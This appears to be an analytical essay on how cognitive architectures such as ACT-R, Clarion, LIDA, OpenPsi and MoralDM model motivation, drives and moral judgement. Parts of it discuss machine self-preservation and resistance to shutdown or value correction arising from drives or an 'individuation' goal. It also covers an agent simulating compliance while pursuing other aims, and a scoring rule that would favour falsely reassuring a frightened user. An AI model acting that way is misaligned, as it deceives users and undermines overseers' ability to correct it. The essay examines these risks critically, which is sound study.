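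Suppose the finder has decided to return the wallet. Walking to the owner's house works 90 per cent of the time and takes ten minutes, while posting the wallet works half the time and takes three. If the goal is worth ten minutes, walking has a utility of −1 and posting has 2, so the finder posts it. If the goal is worth forty minutes, walking has 26 and posting has 17, so the finder walks. A higher goal value makes the agent accept more effort for a better chance of success, whether the goal is to return wallets or to steal them.

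This version had trouble matching human data. *Learning to Choose the Most Effective Strategy*, by Gray, Schoelles and Sims, reports that small changes to a task called Blocks World led people to rely more on memory and less on the display, or the reverse. The default mechanism failed to reproduce how people learned these trade-offs, and the researchers then tried four ways of counting a strategy's successes and failures. The later equation has no goal value. According to the course notes, no strong theory or evidence favours any particular learning rule of this kind, so the wallet example depends on a mechanism that could change again.

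### Goals as memories

Older versions of ACT-R kept goals in a stack. A new subgoal went on top, and when the agent completed it, the goal underneath reappeared intact, however long the interruption had lasted. In 2002 the psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton argued that people have no special store for goals. On their account, goals are ordinary memories that lose activation over time and compete with older goals that have not fully faded. A person can return to a suspended goal only if they strengthened it enough at the outset and later come across a cue that brings it back. They tested this account by simulating people's response times and errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs and often have to postpone one move until they have made several others.

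Ritter and colleagues describe how ACT-R 5, released in 2001, had already divided the old goal module into the imaginal module and a smaller goal module, so that goals would contain little inessential information. The goal buffer holds one chunk, and once a goal leaves it, ACT-R has to retrieve that goal from declarative memory.

Someone who finds a wallet might put it in a drawer, intending to return it the next day, and never think of it again. To the owner, this looks like theft. The finder may rightly judge theft to be wrong, but the goal that judgement produced has faded, and seeing the wallet on the kitchen table might have revived it. An experiment on honesty in an ACT-R agent would therefore need to determine whether the agent forgot to return the wallet or did not care about returning it.

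If goals are memories, motivation could depend on how active they are. Yang describes a model of this by Herlambang, Taatgen and Cnossen, built in a related architecture called PRIMs. The model selects whichever of several competing goals has the highest activation. The task goal's activation falls over time, and performance falls with it. This explains how tired people drift away from a task, and the explanation would apply equally to a harmful task such as theft.

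### Motivation as effort

Yang and Stocco's *A Model of Motivation and Effort Allocation in the ACT-R Cognitive Architecture* reintroduced a goal value while keeping the newer learning rule. It added a number, M, to the chunk in the goal buffer. When the agent achieves the goal, it receives M as its reward, which changes the utilities of the rules that led to the goal. Since ACT-R measures reward in units of time, M can represent either how much the goal is worth or the longest time the agent will spend on it.

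The model follows a psychological theory called the Expected Value of Control, according to which people choose how much mental effort to make by weighing its likely benefits against its cost:

EVC = Σ P(outcome) × value(outcome) − cost(effort)

The probabilities depend on the situation and on how much effort the person makes. The equation resembles PG − C, with mental effort as the cost.

In a first simulation, ten rules competed to do the same abstract task, ranging from quick rules with little reward to slow ones with more. At medium difficulty, ACT-R most often chose the seventh rule. It moved to the ninth when the researchers made the task harder and to the sixth when they made it easier. A larger payoff moved the choice from the fourth rule to the fifth. These results agree with the theory's predictions, but the simulation used no human data, and the researchers had set the costs and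 rewards to follow curves suggested by earlier work on the theory. The simulation shows that ACT-R can perform this kind of calculation. Yang also says that people may put in less effort, or give up, when a task becomes too hard, but the shift from the seventh rule to the ninth does not reproduce that.

The second simulation used the Simon task, in which participants press a left or right button depending on the shape they see. They usually respond more slowly and less accurately when the shape appears on the opposite side from the correct button. The model retrieves the instruction for the shape, may check its intended response and correct it, and then responds. An earlier version could check only once. Yang and Stocco removed this limit and treated the number of checks as a measure of effort. The model made an average of 0.54 checks when M was below 2.5 and 1.01 when M was at least 7.5.

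Yang and Stocco compared the model with data that Boksem, Meijman and Lorist published in 2006. Participants in that experiment also saw a cue before each shape, and the cue was valid 80 per cent of the time. The model reproduced the effects of position and of misleading cues. It also slowed down after errors, as the participants did. The earlier version had not done this with any combination of parameters, so Yang and Stocco attribute the slowing to the motivation mechanism. But they made two changes, adding M and allowing unlimited checks, and the published comparison does not separate their effects.

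For these comparisons, Yang's dissertation fixed ten parameters, including a learning rate of 0.4, a decay rate of 0.1, 40 milliseconds per rule and an M of 1. It shows the agreement with human data in graphs but gives no numerical measure of fit. Taatgen and Anderson warn that free parameters weaken a model's predictive power, because they let the modeller influence the outcome, and that a valid model should predict behaviour as well as describe it. By this standard the evidence is modest. In particular, M stayed at 1 throughout the main comparison, so the comparison does not test whether changing M captures the difference between a motivated and an unmotivated person.

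Over six successive periods, both the participants and the model became slower and less accurate. Yang modelled fatigue by making every rule take longer as the trials went on, and she chose the constants for the best fit. By her formula, each rule takes about 32 milliseconds longer after 400 trials. Some of the model's slowing was therefore assumed rather than caused by its motivation.

Even if the model fitted the data perfectly, it would not show which goals are worth pursuing, because M applies to whatever goal is in the buffer. With M at 300, the finder might spend five minutes looking for the wallet's owner or trying to guess the PIN of the owner's bank card. The model explains how hard someone works for a goal, but the modeller decides the goal and how much it matters. The model also has only one M, for one current goal. To give up a delivery to help an injured person, an agent would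 have to notice a second goal and compare it with the first, which the Simon task never requires.

### Curiosity

Curiosity seems a better candidate for something an agent wants for its own sake. *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture* (2024) presents a model that receives a reward whenever it matches knowledge from memory to its current situation. The paper treats this reward as the pleasure of discovering a pattern. As the agent repeats a task, compilation replaces retrievals with direct rules, so there are fewer matches to reward and the agent becomes bored.

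The task was to find a way through mazes of three sizes, ten of each. Before every round, a rule for continuing competed with a rule for stopping. The rule for continuing started with a utility of 10 and the rule for stopping with 5. With noise set at 0.5, the agent would at first stop only about once in 1,200 choices. Each round ended with a reward of 0, which lowered the utility of continuing. Matches brought rewards between 2 and 18, depending on how curious the agent was supposed to be. The researchers compared an agent that moved at random with one that searched systematically and one that also remembered successful routes.

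More curiosity lowered the completion rate for agents with simpler ways of thinking and raised it for those with more complex ones, so stronger motivation does not always help an agent with its own task. The researchers compared the models with a curiosity-driven agent from deep reinforcement learning, but this does not establish that human curiosity works in the same way. They present their mechanism's use of ACT-R's existing functions as a strength, although they had to alter the program so that compiled rules would not inherit the reward.

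In a separate study, Nagashima and Morita (2024) showed participants recruited online a visualisation of how several curiosity models behaved and asked them to judge the models' traits. The judgements differed between models, but not consistently in the way the models' designs would suggest. People relied more on visible behaviour than on the processes behind it. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to recognise an agent's values by watching it, since someone watching the wallet's finder would have even less evidence. In the more recent *A Computational Analysis of the Behavior of an ACT-R–Based Curiosity Model*, Nagashima and Morita describe connecting the principles of curiosity with the processes that carry them out as an important open challenge.

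The curious agent has something like a standing evaluation, because any task that involves matching can earn the reward. It would pass the second of the four tests, on working across tasks, more easily than an agent that only has a high M. But it could find a locked phone inside the wallet as interesting a puzzle as who owns the wallet.

### Stress and core affect

Other researchers have added bodily states and feelings to ACT-R. Christopher Dancy and colleagues built ACT-R/Phi, which connects the architecture to HumMod, a simulation of human physiology, and used it in 2015 to model stress. A body gives an agent states that can be better or worse for it, whatever its current task. In the wallet example, stress might make the finder forget the owner's address or act before remembering it. Either would change what the finder does without changing how much the owner matters to the finder.

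In 2018, Ion Juvina and colleagues came closer to a mechanism for values by extending ACT-R to include core affect, the basic feeling of being well or unwell, calm or excited. The extension relates emotional memories to reward. A memory can come up in many different tasks, whereas a utility belongs to a single rule, so a positive value on the finder's memory of the neighbour could influence whether the finder returns the wallet, helps with the shopping or calls an ambulance. That value would still depend on the rewards the agent learned it from. If the modeller rewarded the finder only with money, the finder would come to value a neighbour who tipped well more than one who needed help.

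## What do architectures with built-in drives add?

In some cognitive architectures, the agent's goals and rewards come from built-in drives, so nobody has to write them for each task. If one of those drives is for fairness or for looking after others, the architecture contains something close to a value. Kotseruba and Tsotsos single out Clarion for relating drives to emotion, personality and decision-making. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has developed Clarion since the 1990s. LIDA and the Psi family of architectures rely on feelings and on needs that the agent tries to keep in balance.

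### Clarion's two levels

*Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) describes Clarion as having four subsystems. One chooses actions, and another stores facts and reasons with them. The motivational subsystem contains drives and goals, and the metacognitive subsystem selects the current goal, generates rewards and regulates the other subsystems. Each subsystem has an explicit level of symbols and rules, which is relatively accessible to consciousness, and an implicit level of small neural networks, which is not.

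Suppose a hiker simulated in Clarion stops for lunch with a friend, having carried all the food they packed together. At the explicit level, a rule might recommend dividing the food equally. At the implicit level, a network that scores actions using values learned from past rewards might recommend starting to eat. Clarion picks one of the two recommendations at random, with probabilities that the metacognitive subsystem can adjust. A rule against taking the friend's share is therefore weaker than a prohibition in Soar, and the hiker can act on habit despite knowing the right rule.

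Motivation has the same two levels, with implicit drives and explicit goals. Hunger, for example, is a drive that might give rise to the goal of finding food. In *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* (2009), Sun argued that an architecture needs both. Wilson, Helie and Sun add in their tutorial slides, *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, that several drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one goal at a time.

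### Seventeen primary drives

In *Potential of full human–machine symbiosis through truly intelligent cognitive systems*, Sun (2017) lists seventeen primary drives, which he takes to be largely innate. Six are mostly bodily: food, water, sleep, reproduction, avoiding danger and avoiding unpleasant stimuli. The other eleven are mostly social. Approach drives respond to signs of reward, avoidance drives respond to signs of punishment and bring anxiety, and some drives do both.

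| Drive | What it moves the agent to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation and belongingness | Associate with others and join groups | Both |
| Dominance and power | Have power over others | Approach |
| Recognition and achievement | Excel and be seen as competent | Approach |
| Autonomy | Resist control or influence by others | Both |
| Deference | Willingly follow or serve someone of higher status | Both |
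| Similance | Identify with others and imitate them | Both |
| Fairness | Treat others fairly and be treated fairly | Both |
| Honour | Follow social norms and avoid blame | Avoidance |
| Nurturance | Care for others in need | Approach |
| Conservation | Preserve and organise things | Avoidance |
| Curiosity | Explore and gain knowledge | Approach |

Sun bases the list on earlier inventories of human needs, mainly those of the psychologists Henry Murray and Steven Reiss. Agents can acquire further drives through conditioning or instruction.

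Fairness, honour and nurturance are the closest to moral values, but much of their content is left unspecified. The honour drive makes an agent want to follow norms but doesn't specify which ones. Sun argues that a robot could have this need and act on it if it had learned the relevant norms. A robot that learned the norms of a criminal gang could satisfy the same drive by keeping the gang's secrets.

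### Hunger against fairness

Sun's papers give the strength of a drive as

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive, and the deficit measures how much the agent lacks what the drive is for, or how sensitive it is to that lack. The gain scales the product of the two, and the baseline is the drive's strength when nothing in the situation concerns it. A fuller version by Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2015), in *Emotion*, multiplies three gains, which apply to all drives, to all drives of one type and to the individual drive. A designer could make an agent more anxious in general by raising the gain for avoidance drives.

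If every gain is 1 and every baseline is 0, a drive's strength is its deficit times its stimulus. The hiker has a hunger deficit of 0.8, and the sight of the food provides a stimulus of 0.5, so hunger has a strength of 0.40. Fairness has a deficit of 0.3 but a stimulus of 0.9, because the friend packed half the lunch. Its strength is 0.27, so hunger is stronger. If a better breakfast had cut the hunger deficit to 0.5, hunger would have a strength of 0.25 and fairness would be stronger, even though the hiker's moral knowledge and the friend's claim to half the food would be unchanged.

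This is realistic as psychology, since hungry people may well share less, but it is a weakness in a value that should keep guiding choice under pressure. A designer could give fairness a baseline of 0.2, which would raise it to 0.47 and put it ahead of hunger even after the poor breakfast. But hunger would again be stronger than fairness in an agent with a hunger deficit of 1 and a stimulus of 0.5.

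Hunger can also make an agent look for food, while fairness may only respond to an unfairness the agent has already noticed. In one example from the slides, the strength of the food drive is

0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

With a deficit of 0.8 and no food in sight, the hunger drive still has a strength of about 0.23. A fairness drive with a baseline of 0 would have no strength until something in the situation triggered it.

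Wilson and colleagues add that the aim is to satisfy drives moderately, an idea they trace to Aristotle. This makes sense for food, but applied literally to fairness, it would mean that a hiker who had been generous all morning felt less need to share at lunch. This problem can be avoided because, according to the slides, the deficit can also represent an innate sensitivity, which need not fall when the agent does something fair.

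### How drives vote for goals

The slides describe two ways of getting from drives to a goal. In the winner-take-all method, the strongest drive wins and the agent adopts the goal that serves it best, so the hungry hiker eats everything. The developers prefer a method in which every drive can vote for several goals:

goal strength = Σ relevance × drive strength

The sum covers all the drives, and relevance measures how well the goal serves each drive.

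Eating the whole lunch might have a relevance of 1 to hunger and 0 to fairness. Sharing it might have a relevance of 0.5 to hunger, because the hiker still gets half, and 1 to fairness. With the original strengths of 0.40 and 0.27, eating everything scores 0.40, while sharing scores 0.20 + 0.27 = 0.47. Sharing scores higher even though hunger is the stronger drive. Voting favours compromises, so a moderate concern for others can affect the agent's choice without being stronger than every selfish drive.

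In the slides, the agent picks the goal with the highest score, and the current goal gets a bonus so that the agent does not keep switching. Sun's papers instead describe a random choice in which stronger goals are more likely to be picked. If the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, were 0.1, the hiker would share the lunch about two times in three.

Clarion's drives also supply the reward, because the agent learns from how well an outcome satisfies them. Feeding a hungry person could satisfy the nurturance drive whether on a mountain, in a hospital or at sea. According to the slides, the world provides no simple reward number, so the metacognitive subsystem has to calculate one, with either a neural network or a set of rules. People still have to train the network or write the rules, and decide what counts as fair or caring, but drives let them do this work once for many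 tasks.

The agent must also recognise when a drive is relevant. Sun concedes that Clarion's small networks hold limited implicit knowledge and that Clarion cannot communicate in natural language. He proposes adding language models to it. Without them, a promise the hiker made in conversation would provide no stimulus for the fairness drive unless a programmer translated it into a form Clarion could use.

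### What Clarion's simulations have tested

Clarion is a working program, and its developers have compared several models built in it with human data. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list models of personality, coping with bullying at school, poor performance under pressure and stereotyping caused by social anxiety. The personality model gives each type of person different baselines and deficits for Clarion's drives. Clarion has also simulated moral judgements.

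The stereotyping model is the most instructive about values. It reproduces a 2003 experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which participants saw a black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Participants who were under social stress because they expected their responses to become public were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun after a black face. The Clarion model used only the honour drive, with the deficit determined by a person's general anxiety and the stimulus provided by the public setting. When the drive became very strong, the model relied more on its implicit level, which is more susceptible to stereotypes.

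Sun says that the simulation matched the human data. If its explanation is right, a stronger wish to follow norms and avoid blame can make people behave less fairly. Designers therefore can't assume that strengthening a moral drive will make an agent fairer.

Sun's group also put honour in competition with other drives. Up to 120 agents with drives for food, reproduction and honour searched a grid for food, which was worth 50 units of energy. The rules required an agent that found food to put 20 of those units into a common store for the needy, but it could cheat and keep them all. The researchers varied the gain, or weighting, of each drive, the amount of food, and how reliably cheats were caught and punished. Agents with a relatively strong food drive generally lived longer. When food was plentiful, a weaker honour drive also helped agents survive. When food was scarce, the gains made little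 difference because agents had to concentrate on food to survive.

Changing a gain can therefore affect how well agents do without changing their rules. But lifespan measures how much honour harms an agent, not how reliably the agent contributes. The agents also had only six possible actions, and the experimenters had already decided what honour required. A robot that pursues all seventeen drives in a human community remains a proposal.

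### Feelings as values in LIDA

LIDA, which Stan Franklin and colleagues developed at the University of Memphis, uses feelings instead of a fixed list of drives. It is based on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. Many specialised processes compete for attention, and the winner's content is sent to all the others, which helps recruit a response. LIDA repeats this cycle five to ten times a second.

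Franklin's group regards feelings as the way evolution implemented values in animals. An animal that finds sweetness pleasant and injury painful has general preferences suited to its environment, without needing to reason about them. Feelings also allow quite different options to be compared on a common scale. The hiker's hunger and sympathy for the friend could both influence the next action in a fraction of a second.

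Wallach, Franklin and Allen apply this to ethics in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. They argue that values affect habits and quick reactions as well as deliberate choices, and that many moral decisions use the same mechanisms as any other decision. A complex dilemma takes many cycles, during which rules can also come to the agent's attention. Success reinforces a response, while failure inhibits it and sometimes prompts the agent to re-examine its criteria. What the agent learns therefore depends on what counts as success. If the hiker eats the whole lunch and the friend politely says nothing, the hiker might learn to do it again.

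LIDA is both a theory and a set of software tools, and the theory covers much more than the software implements. Wallach and colleagues state that no existing computer system can make sophisticated moral decisions, and they explain how LIDA could be adapted to do so. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014), in *LIDA*, include motivation through emotions in the architecture, and McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) expand it into a system that ranges from rapid alarms to deliberation and planning. Researchers have built software agents on LIDA, including a care agent, but these agents do not implement the whole theory.

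### Needs and modulators in the Psi family

Two further architectures, MicroPsi (Joscha Bach) and OpenPsi (Ben Goertzel and colleagues), are based on the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory. In these systems, each need has a target level, and a shortfall produces an urge. Needs determine what the agent pursues, while separate settings called modulators determine how it thinks and acts, for example how much detail it takes in and how readily it switches goals.

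Modulators can change how an agent treats others even if its needs stay the same. A hiker in a hurry might take in so little detail that they don't notice a friend is hungry. The hiker's need to care for others would be intact, but the friend's hunger would not trigger it.

MicroPsi and OpenPsi both have running versions. MIT Media Lab's *MicroPsi* page describes agents that perceive and make decisions autonomously, and an interest in how motivation shapes cooperation, competition, communication and deception. Social needs can lead to lying as well as helping. OpenPsi's earlier implementations were for agents with bodies.

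Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, adapt OpenPsi to an agent that mostly talks. Its needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation, nurturing and legitimacy, which covers ethical and safety boundaries. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range instead of maximising it, so it should not press endless care on someone who doesn't want it. The strength of an urge is

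urge = importance × φ(target − current level)

where φ is a function that can make large shortfalls much more urgent than small ones. The paper calls the second quantity in the brackets a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is the current level of satisfaction, because otherwise a growing deficit would weaken the urge.

These needs and urges determine six modulators: how positive the agent's outlook is, its arousal, its tendency to approach or avoid, its attention to detail, its focus, and how it divides attention between the user and its own thoughts. The agent then interprets the situation and chooses a type of action, such as clarifying, empathising or staying silent, before producing any words. In the paper's example, a distressed student raises the agent's needs for nurturing and competence. The agent empathises, then guides the student through a breathing exercise.

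To choose an action, the agent scores each candidate as follows:

score = Σ_i w_i × (Π_j C_ij)^(1/p_i) × Π_k (1 − D_ik)

For each goal i, w is its weight, the C terms are the p considerations in favour of the action, and the D terms are objections. Mikeda and Goertzel say that strong objections, especially about legitimacy or safety, have veto-like force. In the formula they are weaker than a veto, because an objection reduces only the contribution of its own goal.

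Suppose a frightened user wants to hear that a lump is harmless. Nurturing has a weight of 2 and legitimacy a weight of 1. False reassurance scores 0.9 on nurturing, but a total objection reduces its legitimacy term to 0, so its score is 2 × 0.9 + 0 = 1.8. Advising the user to see a doctor scores 0.4 on nurturing and 0.9 on legitimacy, for a total of 1.7, so the agent would prefer the false reassurance. An objection would be a true veto if it multiplied the whole sum. Even then, the final choice also depends on a faster process that responds to the most pressing need and has more influence when urgency is high.

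These are problems with a design, not observed failures. Mikeda and Goertzel say that their proposal is neither a complete implemented system nor a fully validated theory, and that its representation of values and legitimacy needs more formal work. They also worry that an agent could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. To address this, they propose keeping inspectable records of the agent's motivational states and actions. Such records would help only if the recorded needs actually drove the agent.

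### Does trust require human-like drives?

Sun has a more ambitious reason for giving machines drives. He thinks people can fully trust autonomous machines only if the machines have human-like intrinsic motivation.

1. Designers cannot specify in advance what an agent should want in every complex or unpredictable situation, so an autonomous agent needs motives of its own.
2. When nobody can predict the situation, an agent's stable needs are something others can still rely on.
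3. Understanding someone's motives makes their behaviour predictable, and deeper trust can grow from this.
4. People evolved to understand and trust those with motives similar to their own, because their ancestors depended on groups to survive.
5. Full trust in an autonomous machine therefore requires it to have similar motives.

The first premise is plausible, and Soar's need for new reward rules in new tasks supports it. The second is weaker than it seems. The hiker's needs for food and fairness are always present, but which one determines the hiker's behaviour depends on whether the hiker has had breakfast. Someone relying on the hiker to share would have to know how strong each drive is, as well as which drives the hiker has.

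Predictability is also not enough for trust. We may distrust a rival because we understand their desire for power. People also can't always tell what motivates a machine, as Nagashima and Morita found with their models of curiosity, so they might trust a machine that only seemed to have human motives as much as one that had them.

The conclusion also depends on what trust means. Sun contrasts "real" trust with the limited trust people place in robotic vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, and defines real trust partly as a tendency to rely on others with similar motives. That definition rules out a machine with very different motives. He also mentions a simpler definition, the estimated likelihood that an agent will help to achieve another's goals. A machine with no human drives could earn that kind of trust through a good record and sound constraints.

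Sun argues that similar motives matter more for trust than similar experiences. Some people say we could never fully trust a machine because it has never lost a parent or had a heart attack. Sun replies that we don't withhold trust from a young person who has had neither experience.

A more serious objection is that some human motives would be dangerous in a machine. Clarion's list of drives includes one for power over others and one to resist their control. The drive to avoid danger could become a drive for self-preservation, which would give a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. A machine with all three drives would be very human-like, but people would have good reason not to trust it with anything important.

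Sun's account suggests a reply, because he says that social ties, social needs, norms and mutual dependence limit the choices of autonomous agents. He considers motives of this kind extremely important. They do limit most people most of the time. But in Clarion these limits work largely through further drives, such as honour and affiliation, which a strong enough drive for power can outweigh. Dependence on others may also restrain a powerful machine less than it restrains a person.

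A designer could instead set the gain and baseline for dominance to zero. This would make the machine less like a typical human, but people can understand and trust someone with no interest in power. Sun's argument therefore supports selected social drives, such as fairness and nurturance, more than it supports copying human motivation as a whole.

Self-preservation may be harder to leave out. The agent that Mikeda and Goertzel propose has no body to protect, yet self-preservation is part of "individuation", one of its two highest goals. Individuation also includes keeping a coherent identity, respecting safety limits and avoiding destabilising change. The goal meant to keep the agent within safe limits could therefore also make it resist an operator who wants to correct its values.

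## Can these architectures reproduce human moral judgement?

Researchers have built several models that reproduce human moral judgements, and the most thorough attempt in a cognitive architecture uses Clarion. Many of these models address trolley problems, thought experiments made famous by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge into its path. A model of moral judgement has to explain why people tend to accept the first action and reject the second, although both sacrifice one life to save five.

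### Emotion against reason

The best-known explanation, from the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, is that the thought of pushing someone triggers a quick emotional reaction against it, and slower reasoning about the number of lives has to overcome that reaction. Philosophers call a judgement based on a rule such as "do not kill" deontological, and one based on the total of good and bad consequences utilitarian. Greene's theory also separates "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, which evoke strong emotion, from "impersonal" ones like the switch.

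In *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (2018), Bretz and Sun built models of this theory and one of their own in Clarion and compared them. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning* (Hajdas, 2025) describes the two designs. The first follows Greene in separating fast emotional verdicts from slow calculations, and divides the work between the subsystem that chooses actions and the one that reasons. The second rejects a strict division between emotion and reason. Implicit and explicit processes both contribute to the judgement, and the agent's drives influence it. For instance, a drive to care for others could count both in favour of saving the five people on the track and against hurting the one on the bridge.

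Both models rate how permissible an action is and produce a simulated response time, which Bretz and Sun compared with those of human participants. The first model reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on impersonal dilemmas. The second captured all the main features of the data. Bretz and Sun say their theory also explains findings beyond those that originally supported Greene's.

Greene's theory suggests why impersonal dilemmas might cause trouble for a model. If only emotion counts against sacrificing someone, a model should approve of almost any sacrifice that saves more lives when the dilemma evokes little emotion. People also consider other factors. In data that Moore, Clark and Kane published in 2008, approval of killing one person to save several was higher when the victim would have died anyway, and when the killing saved the life of the person deciding.

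Bretz and Sun's comparison still favours their own theory in two ways. They derived that theory from Clarion but had to translate Greene's into Clarion's terms, so the failure of the model of Greene's theory could be a fault of the translation. The model of their own theory can also use Clarion's drives, whose adjustable settings make it easier to match the data.

The losing theory was also contested. McGuire and colleagues argued in 2009 that the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas is spurious. Moore, Lee and colleagues dispute this in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*. Response times are also hard to interpret. People who favour pushing usually take longer to answer than people who oppose it, and Greene attributes the delay to reasoning that overrides emotion. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* (2012) considers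 an alternative explanation. A slow answer could also mean that someone found the two options almost equally bad.

### Means, side effects and empathy

In *A Model of Empathy to Shape Trolley Problem Moral Judgements*, Wilson and Scheutz begin with a different explanation, the principle of double effect, which holds that harm is worse as a means to an end than as a side effect. In the footbridge case, the person's body stops the trolley. In the switch case, the trolley would miss the five even if nobody were on the side track.

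Their model is a stand-alone calculation, not part of a cognitive architecture. It breaks each option into a sequence of states and gives the option a score called its moral expectation:

ME = Σ_states Σ_facts m × u

Here, u is the utility of a fact, such as "one person is dead". The multiplier m is 1 for most facts and a higher value, μ, for facts that are a means to the goal. The option with the higher score is more permissible.

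Suppose the facts have the following utilities: five people alive 8, one person alive 7, throwing the switch 1, pushing someone −3, the person falling −4, the trolley hitting one person −5, one death −7, the trolley hitting five people −8, and five deaths −35. These numbers are invented, but they respect the order and the constraints that Wilson and Scheutz set. If each fact counts once, the scores are:

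| Value of μ | Throw the switch | Push | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −11 | −36 |
| 2 | −2 | −23 | −36 |
| 4 | 0 | −47 | −36 |

When μ is 2, pushing is better than doing nothing, contrary to most people's judgement. Raising μ to 4 makes pushing worse than doing nothing, while throwing the switch remains permissible. The modeller's choice of μ alone changes the verdict from the utilitarian one to the usual human one.

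Wilson and Scheutz compared their model with the percentage of people who had approved of the action in each of six trolley scenarios. The correlation was 0.949, where 1 is a perfect linear match. In the scenario that divided people most evenly, with 48 per cent approval, the model scored the action and doing nothing almost equally. Versions without the multiplier, or with equal utilities for all facts, matched people's judgements less well.

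However, the model relied heavily on Wilson and Scheutz's own judgement. They ranked fourteen facts by intuition to explain six scenarios, and decided by hand which facts were means. They report that changing the utilities made no difference to the results as long as the order stayed the same, but that changing the order could have a large effect. The match therefore shows that their intuitions and the principle of double effect together give judgements close to the participants', but not that a machine could work out the moral structure of a scene for itself.

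They then added empathy as a further weight on facts about a person. This weight is the product of three factors: the emotion the agent attributes to the person, how connected the agent feels to them, and how motivated the agent is to protect them. The first factor is always −1 because the person on the track is assumed to be afraid. The second grows with genetic relatedness. The third is larger for a two-year-old than for an adult. It should be negative to cancel the first factor's minus sign, but the printed formula omits this.

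In the example above, let μ be 2 and let the person on the side track be the bystander's two-year-old son, with an empathy weight of 3. Throwing the switch now scores −26, because the model triples the weight of the trolley hitting the boy and of his death. Doing nothing scores −22, because the model also triples the weight of his survival. The model selects the option with the higher score, which is to do nothing, so the child lives and the five other people die.

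Human participants show the same tendency. In a 2010 study by Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, the proportion who said they would throw the switch depended on the lone person's age and relation to them. The model's scores correlated with these proportions at 0.85. But Wilson and Scheutz distinguished only two levels of protective motivation. They explain that they drew the line at age two because the data showed the greatest difference there, so they had partly based the model on the data they used to test it.

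### MoralDM and judgement by analogy

People also decide difficult cases by comparing them with earlier ones. MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, combines such comparisons with general rules. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes its design, which centres on sacred values, those that people refuse to trade for anything else. In one scenario, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 would die in the first camp. Most participants in the original experiment did not divert the convoy.

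MoralDM first translates a simplified English description of the scenario into logic, using a database of 1.2 million facts about everyday life. If no sacred value is at stake, it chooses the option with the best consequences. If one is, it becomes less sensitive to numbers and prefers the option that does not violate it, unless the consequences differ by an order of magnitude. In parallel, it looks for earlier cases with a similar causal structure and suggests the same decision. For example, a traffic programme that could save 200 lives in one area instead of 50 in another has much in common with the convoy case. If the rules and the analogy lead to different decisions, MoralDM follows the rules.

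To decide whether two outcomes A and B are close enough to ignore the difference, MoralDM uses the following rule:

A ≈ B if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

A higher k makes the program less sensitive to numbers. Diverting the convoy has a utility of 900, since 1,000 people live and 100 die, and leaving it alone has a utility of −900. Because people would die, Dehghani and colleagues raise k from 0 to 1. They report that the outcomes then count as close and that MoralDM leaves the convoy alone. The printed rule does not produce this result, because the difference is 1,800 and the limit is 900. The program may use another version of the rule, but the example shows that a moral verdict can depend heavily on a technical detail.

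In a first experiment, MoralDM agreed with the majority of participants on all eight scenarios. However, people had preferred the option with the lower total utility in all eight, so a program that always chose that option would have scored just as well. In a second experiment, MoralDM matched people on 11 of 12 scenarios. The rules got 8 right and the analogies 11. For example, the rules did not recognise Israeli land as a sacred value for Israelis, but the program could still decide by comparing the scenario with one about a nature reserve. The language system could not translate eight of the twelve scenarios, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

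Comparing each new case with every old one also becomes impractical as experience grows. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) call this computationally intractable and psychologically implausible for a memory of human size. They extended MoralDM with a model of how people retrieve relevant cases, and tested it on scenarios that are easy to confuse.

### Learning not to take another's apple

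Alessio Plebe's MOral Neural Engine (MONE) has to act on what it has learned, whereas the models described so far give verdicts on written scenarios. *Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour* (Plebe, 2015) presents MONE as a first attempt to simulate moral behaviour with a model of the brain. *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (Plebe, 2014) describes a related model that shows the basic idea. One part, based on the orbitofrontal cortex, represents how valuable things are. Another, based on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, compares these values with negative ones stored in a simulated amygdala.

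According to Hajdas, MONE sees objects and chooses whether to collect and eat them. Some of the apples belong to someone else, and the model learns from the consequences of taking them. This learning is meant to represent how guilt and shame develop through other people's reactions. Plebe ran three successive simulations, adding factors such as hunger, and found that the agent came to eat apples that were not its own less often. He concluded that moral behaviour of this kind depends on an intact amygdala, and that balancing norms against needs such as hunger depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Both conclusions agree with findings from neuroscience.

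MONE comes closer to having a value than a model that only produces ratings, because what it has learned changes its behaviour, even when it is hungry. But stealing is the only moral situation in the simulation. Nothing indicates that the agent would refrain from taking someone's coat, and a group that punished it for leaving apples alone would presumably teach it to steal.

Alexei Samsonovich's eBICA, an architecture with emotions, also produces social behaviour rather than verdicts. Its agents can hit, greet, ignore or yield to one another. A "moral schema" specifies what an agent regards as normal, such as its own standing in the group, and makes the agent more likely to take actions that restore this state. Samsonovich compared groups made up entirely of simulated agents with groups that included people. Hajdas reports that the schemas reproduced human-like behaviour, such as maintaining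 a hierarchy, but that there were no specific performance figures. Calling these schemas moral is also questionable, since an agent could follow one by hitting a rival to regain its rank.

### The gap in ACT-R and Soar

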